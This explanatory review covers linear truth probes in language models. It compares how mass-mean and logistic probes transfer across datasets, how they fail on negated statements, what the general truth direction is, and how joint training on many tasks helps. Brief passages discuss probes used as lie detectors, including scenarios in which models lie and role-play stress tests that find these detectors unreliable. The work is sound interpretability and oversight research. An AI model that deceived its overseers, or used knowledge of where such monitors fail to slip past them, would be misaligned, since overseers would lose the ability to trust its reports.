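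Experiments on real activations support the example and add a practical reason to avoid the correction. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) gradually phased out the correction, mainly to study probes transferred between models, but they also report results within single Qwen and Gemma models. Probes trained to detect harmful requests in one dataset had an AUROC of 0.976 on another dataset with plain θ, and 0.916 with a nearly full correction. On TruthfulQA, with training and test questions from the same dataset, a weak correction gave the best AUROC (0.93), compared with 0.87 for plain θ and 0.85 for a nearly full correction.

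A full correction is optimal for data like the training data if Σ is known, so it should have been the best choice on TruthfulQA. But for activations of 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the training sets had only about 100 to 300 examples from which to estimate them. Alpman and Altun split each training set in half and compared the directions from the two halves by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was below 0.2 with a substantial correction and between 0.78 and 0.97 with plain θ. The corrected direction therefore depended mostly on which examples were in the sample.

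### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes on statements about cities, on those statements together with their negations, on "larger than" comparisons, and on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons together. They tested each probe on all eleven true/false datasets. Most strikingly, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, in both the 13B and 70B models and with all three methods. Statements comparing "sixty-one" with "seventy-four" have almost nothing in common with statements about what "silla" means, except that both can be true or false.

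The wording-only classifiers from Garg provide a baseline for four of the mass-mean results. The figures are percentages, and chance is about 50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
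| Larger than | Smaller than | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two rows, the wording gave no help. The last row shows how the same method can fail. A wording-only classifier can learn that "ninety-eight is larger than" usually begins a true statement, but this rule fails completely on "smaller than", where the same opening usually begins a false one. The 13B probe did hardly any better, at 7%, which is consistent with the plot, where the two kinds of comparison separated in opposite directions. When trained on "larger than" alone, the probe had probably learned which number was bigger. It could not rely on this once the training data included the opposite comparison.

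The result for negated cities is harder to explain, because the larger model did worse (37% against 75%). Marks and Tegmark also found, without explaining why, that mass-mean probes in the 70B model performed poorly overall when trained on both plain and negated cities, but well when trained on both kinds of number comparison. So the probes' performance depended on their training data even in the model where the datasets aligned best on the plots.

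The choice of method mattered less. Averaged over the test datasets, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and CCS in the 13B and 70B models, but less accurate in the 7B model. Marks and Tegmark claimed in an earlier workshop abstract that mass-mean probing "generalizes better" than the other techniques, but the full paper claims only that it generalizes about as well. Mass-mean probing did better when they used the directions to change a model's outputs. The similar accuracies mean that the problem in the two-dimensional example had little overall effect on these datasets. Either the covariance was similar across datasets, or true and false statements were far enough apart that a tilted direction could still separate them.

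These accuracies reflect the probe's direction more than its cut-off. Marks and Tegmark centred their data, so a probe's boundary always ran through the middle of the activations, and all the datasets were balanced between true and false. Someone checking a single statement has no such dataset to centre on, so the cut-off can be wrong, as it was on sentences OPT generated.

Transfer is also mixed in newer models. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25, its AUROC averaged 0.96 on plain cities, negated cities and conjunctions, which replicates the earlier transfer from numbers to facts with a different model and numerical task. But a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly, and the probe trained on plain cities did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following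 cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

The counting failure occurred even though the truth of the five-city statements was readable. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones of the same kind, while a probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on them. A model can judge the two-city version without counting, by checking each city separately. Truth was readable in both versions, but along different directions. The five-city statements are also longer, however, and Poulis and colleagues note that they can't rule out an effect of length.

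In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using logistic regression on four of the Geometry of Truth datasets and holding out each one in turn for testing. The average AUROC on the held-out dataset fluctuated between 0.70 and 0.85 across the even-numbered layers from 18 to 32, and was 0.85 at layer 30 but 0.70 at layer 32. These scores are well above chance but far below the near-perfect transfer between the best pairs of datasets. Testing only one layer could have produced either a good result or a mediocre one.

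### The control for probable text

To test whether text probability could explain their results, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", in which probability varies but truth is irrelevant. LLaMA-13B generated its 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, such as fragments of market reports or programming questions. The final token of each passage is either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely, so a probe trained on the dataset learns to tell likely endings from unlikely ones.

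If the truth probes had only been detecting probable text, probes trained on "likely" should have worked just as well. They did work on some datasets, including the Spanish translations, but were worse than chance on others. The pattern follows the correlation between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B:

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with text probability |
|---|---|
| Translations | .95 |
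| Cities | .85 |
| Negated cities | −.63 |
| Negated translations | −.89 |

In the plain translation dataset, a statement's probability closely tracks whether it is true. A probe trained on number comparisons could therefore have scored well on this dataset by learning probability rather than truth, which weakens the most striking transfer result. The negated translations are a better test because a probe for probability would get most of them wrong. Mass-mean probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities classified 96% of them correctly in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model.

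The control tests only a narrow kind of improbability, because the "likely" passages differ only in their last token. The truth and likelihood directions weren't fully separate either, since shifting activations along the mass-mean direction from "likely" also changed the models' true/false judgments.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for mass-mean probes trained on the same "likely" dataset at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested on the truth datasets. Some probes used ordinary activations, and others used centroids, which are vectors that describe how the layer's feed-forward network transforms its input at a given point. The centroid probes transferred better to truth. The paper interprets this as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement, but expectedness and truth may instead overlap more in how the network transforms its input than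 in the activations. In either case, the gap between probability and truth in this control depends partly on which of the model's vectors a researcher examines.

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) trained mass-mean probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. In one version of the training data, the grammatical sentences came from the least probable 20% and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. This design is stricter than using the "likely" dataset, which only shows what happens to a probe trained on probability alone, because it breaks the correlation between grammaticality and probability during training. The same could be done for truth by training on improbable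 true statements and probable false ones.

Li and Kim's results also show that mass-mean directions don't transfer indiscriminately between tasks. They counted a transfer as successful if the probe clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. Probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon succeeded on about 56% of the grammar datasets. On datasets about other properties, including all eleven truth datasets, grammar probes succeeded only 11% of the time, and probes trained on those datasets succeeded on grammar at about the same rate. But these figures pool truth with properties such as how easy a sentence is to picture, so they don't show the rate of transfer between grammar and truth alone.

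### Plausible events and common beliefs

Truth correlates with more than text probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that probes on natural text may detect style, topic or the frequency of a claim instead of truth. Templates remove most differences in style, but true and false sentences can still differ in the plausibility of what they describe, which is distinct from the probability of their words.

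Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found that models also represent this kind of plausibility. They sorted sentences into four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference in activations between matched sentences, which is the mass-mean method applied to pairs. They then tested the resulting directions on other datasets by checking which sentence of a pair lay further along the direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. Some of the test pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

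This makes plausibility a more serious alternative explanation than text probability. A model could assign a high probability to "The city of Paris is not in France" token by token and still represent the sentence as describing something absurd. If so, a plausibility direction would label negated statements correctly, and the tests that rule out text probability would not rule it out. Lepori and colleagues didn't test their directions on true and false statements, so we don't know how much plausibility and truth directions overlap. The best evidence that they differ is that Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear classifiers lost only part of their accuracy on Servedio and colleagues' more plausible falsehoods.

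Common belief is harder to separate from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues partly tested this with statements people used to believe, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They scored all the statements with probes trained on the Geometry of Truth data, in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B.

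Without any role-play, the two kinds of falsehood had nearly the same average score at every layer. If the probe responded to whether a claim had been believed in any period, the once-accepted falsehoods should have scored higher. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell the two kinds apart. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

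This counts against the idea that the probes detect whether people have ever widely believed a claim, but they could still detect what people believe now. Modern writers mention the aether mostly to explain that it doesn't exist, so current opinion and truth agree on these statements. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief. Separating truth from current opinion would take statements that most people get wrong but that the model has learned correctly. Even then, the probe might be following what experts write.

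## Negated statements and the second direction

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else, so a probe that detects truth should also work on the negated version. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that SAPLMA-style classifiers fail this test, and took the failure as a sign that the classifiers were not detecting truth. Later work traced the failure to a second direction in the activations, which separates true from false statements but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated ones.

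### Classifiers that fail on "not"

The two philosophers rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear classifier on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. They read the activation of the last word before the full stop at layers 52, 56 and 60. They used statements on the six original topics and 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, for example "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements are true.

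In the first test, they trained classifiers on affirmative statements from every topic except one, then tested them on that topic's negated statements. In the second, they trained classifiers on the affirmative statements from all topics and the negated statements from the topic not being tested. A classifier tested on negated facts had therefore seen the affirmative version of every test statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The table gives percentage accuracy.

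| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Facts, negated (first test) | 37 | 37 | 41 |
| Facts, negated (second test) | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| Companies, affirmative | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Companies, negated (first test) | 43 | 46 | 56 |
| Companies, negated (second test) | 60 | 63 | 57 |

Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the classifiers had probably learned some other feature that matches truth on the training data but not in even slightly more general settings. They list several candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". The first candidate doesn't fit their results well, because a classifier that tracked it would label every negated statement false and score about 50%. An accuracy of 37% requires a feature that tends to indicate the opposite of the truth when "not"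 is present.

They also tested CCS, which was 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect "not". They had subtracted each group's average activation to prevent this, which stops a linear probe from giving the two groups different average scores. But their probe was a small non-linear network, which can use other differences between the groups. The result is therefore weak evidence about linear CCS, which Marks and Tegmark later found to be about as accurate as their other probes.

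### How a probe can be accurate and then inverted

A model can have a truth direction despite a failure on negation, as an invented example with two features shows. The first coordinate of each activation represents truth, and the second represents city–country association, which is three times as strong.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
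| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the two affirmative statements points along (1, 3). It labels both correctly by a wide margin but mislabels both negated statements by nearly as much. If the training data contain all four statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0). Association cancels out, so the probe points along (1, 0) and labels all four correctly.

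The activations are the same in both cases and contain a perfect truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann could therefore be right that their classifiers had learned something other than truth, and the model could still have represented truth in a direction that affirmative statements alone could not reveal.

Their second test seems to count against this explanation, because adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little. But they added few of them. The 550 negated company statements made up about 3% of the training data. If a share f of the training statements in the example is negated, the mass-mean probe points along (1, 3(1 − 2f)), and its score for a negated truth is

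1 − 9(1 − 2f)

The score is positive only if f is above 4/9, about 44%. At 3%, it is −7.4, hardly better than the −8 of a probe trained without negated statements. The calculation does not apply exactly to a non-linear classifier, which could learn a separate rule for negated sentences from a small sample, but it does show that a few negated examples are not enough to test whether a shared direction exists.

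### Fitting both directions at once

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with a two-dimensional subspace. They model the activation a of a statement's last token as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation of the dataset the statement comes from, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which has the same effect whatever the polarity. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, whose effect changes sign when the statement contains "not".

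They subtract μ from each activation and choose the two vectors by least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the activations and the model's predictions. In a balanced dataset, this reduces to simple averages. Let t_A be the average true activation minus the average false one among affirmative statements, and t_N the same difference among negated statements. Then

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/4 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/4

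In the Paris example, t_A is (2, 6) and t_N is (2, −6), so the fit separates the truth direction, t_G = (1, 0), from the association direction, t_P = (0, 3).

The polarity-sensitive direction t_P encodes whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". Despite its name, t_P doesn't encode whether "not" is present, because affirmative and negated statements come from separate datasets and subtracting μ removes the average difference between them.

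*Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in the base and instruction-trained versions of LLaMA3-8B, and in the instruction-trained versions of LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. "Universal" in the title refers to this structure appearing in different models, not to one vector that works in all of them. The paper's classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), is trained on simple affirmative and negated statements about a few topics. It distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

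The researchers also tested TTPD on 52 scenarios from earlier work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which a model might lie after receiving some context. TTPD was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference slides by Bürger and colleagues give 93.8% for TTPD. Each scenario accounts for about two percentage points, much less than the gap between TTPD and the other methods.

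Two later papers found the general direction in other models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it to Qwen3-32B and measured an AUROC of 1.0 both among affirmative statements and among negated ones. On 200 held-out statements, the same fixed direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. Detection was weaker at a strict cut-off that let through only 1% of false statements, where the direction identified half of the true ones in the median model.

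Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recovered the structure in Llama-2-7b without truth labels. They gave their method four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched for directions along which the four versions cancel out when added together. The first direction separated statements by whether they were true, the second by whether they would be true without "not", and the third by whether they contained "not".

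Their method always returns perpendicular directions, so the right angles they emphasize between the three directions are not a finding about the model. Four versions of a statement can also differ consistently in at most three ways, so the design could not have revealed a fourth direction. The match with truth was not guaranteed, because the method received no information about which statements were true. The direction it ranked first still separated true statements from false ones.

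### From association to truth across the layers

Bürger and colleagues analyzed LLaMA3-8B at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explained.

| Layer | Share explained by t_G | Share explained by t_P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
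| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger than t_P | declining |

These shares explain the inverted probes between layers 4 and 10. When t_P is longer than t_G, a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as with truth and association in Marks and Tegmark's plots. The inversion should end where the two vectors are equally long, near layer 12. This prediction is only approximate because the probes in this experiment used logistic regression, but they generalized to negated statements from the middle layers on.

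Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. They also say the early-layer probes capture mainly sentence polarity. This is imprecise, because a probe that detected only "not" could not tell true affirmative statements from false ones, and these probes did so almost perfectly. The early layers appear to represent mainly association, as in LLaMA-2-13B.

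In some models, depth alone does not produce the change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on simple geographic statements and tested them on negated ones, before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate example conversations. The probes used activations from about two thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of a prompt that asked whether the statement was true. The table converts the study's d′ scores to AUROC.

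| Model | Affirmative probe on negated statements, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Both base models were still in the inverted state at a depth where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct no longer was. Probes trained on negated statements nevertheless had an AUROC of 1 both before and after fine-tuning, so information about the truth of those statements was available.

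Apertus's own answers had the same problem as the affirmative probes. Before fine-tuning, it answered "False" to almost every negated statement, and its answer probabilities usually ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC 0.27). After fine-tuning, the ranking was perfect. Laubrock suggests that the base model's answers followed the association between city and country, but did not check this statement by statement. Not all base models show this inversion, since Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the negated statements perfectly before any fine-tuning.

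The inverted base models may help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which also came from layers near the end of a base model. If t_G always overtook t_P with depth, those layers should have been the best place to find a probe that handles negation.

### How many dimensions small models need

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, asks how much of the truth signal lies along one direction in 14 models with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The method takes pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one sentence's activation from the other's, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. It uses truth labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

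In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction was enough when all the statements were affirmative. It had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, and adding the next-largest direction did not help (0.931). On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a harder set of facts, the second direction raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If these two vectors are about equally long, t_P is roughly 1.6 times as long as t_G at that layer, so the model resembles a milder version of the Paris example. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs without labelling which were which, the direction along which the pairs differed most was almost the same as t_P (cosine 0.959). In Schouten and Bloem's analysis of a larger model,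 the leading direction corresponded to truth instead.

When the data include negated statements, describing how true and false statements differ takes two directions, because t_A and t_N point different ways. A single direction, t_G, can still classify the statements because it works for both affirmative and negated ones.

Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model has learned the facts less well. The evidence is the gap in AUROC between the direction of largest difference and a linear probe trained on the full activation, which ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 across the 14 models on CounterFact. But a linear probe is also a single direction, so the gap shows only that the direction of largest difference is not the one that separates the statements best, not that truth needs a second dimension. Such a gap also appears when irrelevant variation overlaps with truth.

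The claimed link between the gap and knowledge is also weak. Vicidomini measured knowledge as the share of 200 facts that a model completed correctly, and states that within each model family, the gap shrinks as this share rises. The reported figures include several exceptions. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2b completed slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%) but had a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). Of the two Granite models, the one that completed more facts had a slightly larger gap.

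### Whether the general direction is a basic feature

The fit shows that t_G separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. It does not show whether the model uses t_G as a unit or whether t_G is a sum of several narrower features that happen to agree on the test data. Any vector can be written as a sum of others, so the distinction matters mainly for how t_G behaves on unfamiliar text. A basic truth feature should still track truth there, while the narrower features could stop agreeing.

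Kieron Kretschmar raised this point in a comment on Bürger's summary of the paper. One suggested component was a feature for "true or French, but not both", which is positive for true English sentences and false French ones. In English data it matches truth perfectly, so a fit to English data would include it in t_G. If it were stronger than the other components, the direction would be inverted on French text, as can happen with negated statements.

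Bürger replied that *Truth is Universal* cannot rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. Bürger also pointed out that t_G was fitted to simple statements ending in a full stop and still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, other final punctuation and the lie scenarios. Each of these results excludes some combinations. For example, if t_G included a component that flips between topics, it would have failed on some topics. Bürger agreed that high confidence would require many more tests, and doubted whether elementary features exist at all.

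Negation adds a further difficulty because any two of truth, association and the presence of "not" determine the third. A model could therefore compute the truth of "Paris is not in Japan" by reversing the association between Paris and Japan. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P and t_G appear in the order we would expect from this computation, although the order alone can't prove that the model works this way.

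Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models, which gives some evidence about where the computation happens. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations of the statement's tokens at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement in the base model's answers to negated statements, so the base model's later layers could already use the corrected representation. In Apertus, the same kind of swap produced at most 23%, while copying the activations of the tokens after the statement at layer 10 produced 96%. Fine-tuning thus changed how OLMo 2 represents the negated statement, whereas in Apertus it mainly changed what the model does with the statement afterwards. This evidence bears more on the origin of t_G than on its role, because later layers could still use a direction as a unit even if it is computed from other features.

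Role-play can also separate truth from what a probe has learned. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. The researchers call current lie detection probes "far from reliable" and recommend training data in which truth does not correlate with the features that probes confuse with it. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the correlation between truth and association, but researchers can build such data only for confounding features they already know about.

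## Training one probe on many kinds of task

Researchers can make a probe's training data more varied even if they don't know which features the probe will confuse with truth. A shortcut that works on one dataset, such as preferring short answers, is likely to fail on another, so a probe that has to fit many datasets at once gains less from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by training single linear probes on 41 datasets and applying them to kinds of task absent from the training data.

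### A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Researchers have trained many truth probes on it, and inference-time intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful, also uses it. Liu and colleagues first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA2-7b-chat, and tested them on eight other datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy, where chance is 50.

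| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82 | 54 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned model | 80 | 57 |
| Asking the model | 63 | 63 |

"Asking the model" means prompting it to say whether an answer is correct. The fine-tuned model is a copy that the researchers retrained in full to make this judgment. It transferred almost as badly as the probes, so the failure was due to training data that were too narrow for either method, not to the probes being linear.

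These accuracies depend on a fixed cut-off at zero, which may have been wrong for the new datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. Their TruthfulQA probes averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model, so the direction had failed to transfer. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Correct and incorrect answers were easy to separate in both TruthfulQA and HaluEval, but the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular.

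### Forty-one training datasets and three unseen kinds of task

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 kinds of task. They trained the probe on 14 of these, including reading comprehension, sentiment classification, pronoun resolution and true/false statements, some of them from Azaria and Mitchell. They tested it on the other three: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. They took up to 800 training examples from each dataset, some with a correct answer and some with an incorrect one. "Correct" has a broader meaning here than factual truth. In one dataset, it means labelling a positive film review as positive.

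The probes take as input the outputs of attention heads at the last token. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and each produces 128 numbers. The researchers trained a preliminary probe on every head and measured its accuracy on held-out examples from each training dataset. For each dataset they kept the best one or two heads. They then joined the outputs of the selected heads into one vector and trained the final probe on it. With one head for each of the 41 datasets, the vector has at most 41 × 128 = 5,248 numbers.

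The selected heads can come from different layers, so the resulting direction might not exist in the residual stream at any single layer. Probes trained on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a shared linear readout than for a single direction in the residual stream.

The table shows percent accuracy on the unseen tasks. "Probability" means calling an answer correct when the model assigns it a high enough probability.

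| Test dataset | Asking | Probability | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57 | 58 | 64 | 59 | 70 |
| TriviaQA | 70 | 69 | 71 | 72 | 73 |
| SciQ | 82 | 68 | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| XSum (summaries) | 67 | 52 | 64 | 76 | 79 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 66 | 62 | 81 | 71 | 86 |
| Story Cloze | 66 | 57 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| HellaSwag | 56 | 49 | 64 | 60 | 74 |
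| CoPA | 55 | 73 | 62 | 71 | 88 |
| Average | 65 | 61 | 69 | 70 | 78 |

Average accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks. Adding tasks also added data, but probes trained on ten examples per dataset were about as accurate as those trained on 800, so the gain came mainly from variety. Even the ten-example probes needed another 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the heads.

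Cho and colleagues found a similar benefit from joint training with far fewer datasets. They trained on three datasets and tested on one left out. For Qwen2-7B, average AUROC rose from 0.660 when training on TruthfulQA alone to 0.905 with joint training. For Mistral-7B it rose from 0.394 to 0.806, and for the smallest GPT-2 model it stayed at 0.50. All their models with fewer than a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones were instruction-trained, so GPT-2's size or its lack of instruction training could explain why it didn't benefit.

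Training a probe on several settings together doesn't always beat training it on one well-chosen setting. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on several settings did about as well as the best probe trained on one.

### How good 70% is

Even a perfect truth probe would score below 100% on these datasets, because a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't know all the answers. Liu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model's 78% as an approximate upper limit. By that standard, the mass-mean probe's 70% is 20 points above chance (50%), out of a possible 28.

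They also applied the probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned model's activations. Accuracy rose to 75% for logistic regression and 74% for the mass-mean probe. Fine-tuning had apparently made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate along the directions the probes already used. Much of the fine-tuned model's advantage may therefore come from strengthening an existing signal.

The overall averages overstate the probe's advantage over asking the model. On the three question-answering datasets, the mass-mean probe averaged 71.0% and asking the model averaged 69.5%. Most of the probe's lead came from the other five datasets, where the prompt may have lowered the model's accuracy. For example, the task in CoPA is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The model's accuracy on it rose from 54.5% to 78.5%, higher than either probe's, when the worked examples in the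 prompt came from CoPA instead of a science exam dataset.

Results from two other models also suggest that the lead depends on how well a model answers when asked.

| Model | Asking | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 65 | 69 | 70 |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 73 | 73 | 74 |
| Mistral-7b (base model) | 59 | 72 | 77 |

Mistral-7b was not trained to follow instructions, so asking it directly is a weak baseline. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the mass-mean probe beat asking directly by only about one point. The stronger finding is that one linear readout worked on three unseen kinds of task, where probes trained on TruthfulQA were close to chance.

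Some of the probe's 70% accuracy could still come from shortcuts. In the two summarization datasets, GPT-4 wrote the incorrect summaries, while the correct ones came from the original data. When Liu and colleagues included training examples from the test datasets, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on XSum and from 81% to 96% on CNN/Daily Mail. It rose by no more than 13 points on any other dataset, so the probe had probably learned to recognize GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 also wrote incorrect answers for several of the 41 training datasets, so the probe could have used this cue even without training on the test datasets.

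The short-answer task also partly overlapped with the training data, which included versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into full sentences. SciQ has neither problem, since its wrong answers are options from science exams. The mass-mean probe was 83% accurate on SciQ, which is good evidence of transfer, although asking the model was almost as accurate, at 82%.

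### Labels that the answer alone cannot predict

Training a probe on varied tasks makes shortcuts less useful but doesn't rule them out. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues instead trained on one dataset and chose labels that no feature of the answer could predict by itself.

Three small instruction-trained models each answered 20,000 TriviaQA questions 32 times. The researchers appended "True" or "False" to the answers and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was right.

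| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

All four combinations of answer correctness and appended word are equally common, so neither the answer nor the word predicts the label by itself. If short answers tend to be correct, for example, an ordinary probe could score well by measuring length, but here half of the short answers have label 1 and half have label 0. A probe can beat chance only by using the relation between the answer and the appended word.

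Without retraining the probes, Bhandari and colleagues tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things. They compared a small non-linear network with three linear probes. The table gives AUROCs, and a dash means the result was not significantly better than chance.

| Model and test dataset | Non-linear | Logistic regression | Corrected mass-mean | Plain mass-mean |
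|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, PopQA | 0.65 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3b, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3b, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The non-linear probe was best in five of the six tests. The corrected mass-mean probe had at least 280 training examples for every dimension of the activation, so a poor estimate of the covariance matrix can't explain why it did worse.

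The new labels seem to have improved transfer. Non-linear probes trained in the usual way, to predict directly whether an answer was correct, had lower AUROCs in five of the six transfer tests, but on TriviaQA they did better for two of the three models. These results are consistent with the usual probes relying on cues specific to TriviaQA. However, those probes also used a different token (the end of the answer instead of the appended word), so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

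Balancing the labels protects linear probes better than non-linear ones. Let s be +1 for a short answer and −1 for a long one, and let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". If short answers were always correct and long ones always wrong, the label would be 1 whenever s and t were equal. A linear probe with the score a·s + b·t can't use this rule, because the cases with label 1 score a + b and −(a + b), those with label 0 score a − b and −(a − b), and no cut-off separates the two pairs. A non-linear network can multiply s by t and get every label right using only the answer's length and the word "True" or "False".

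Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probes may do something like this. The linear results are therefore safer evidence that the models represent correctness, but they are modest, at 0.56 to 0.70 where significant. It is also unclear whether the non-linear probes did better because correctness isn't fully linear or because they could exploit such combinations.

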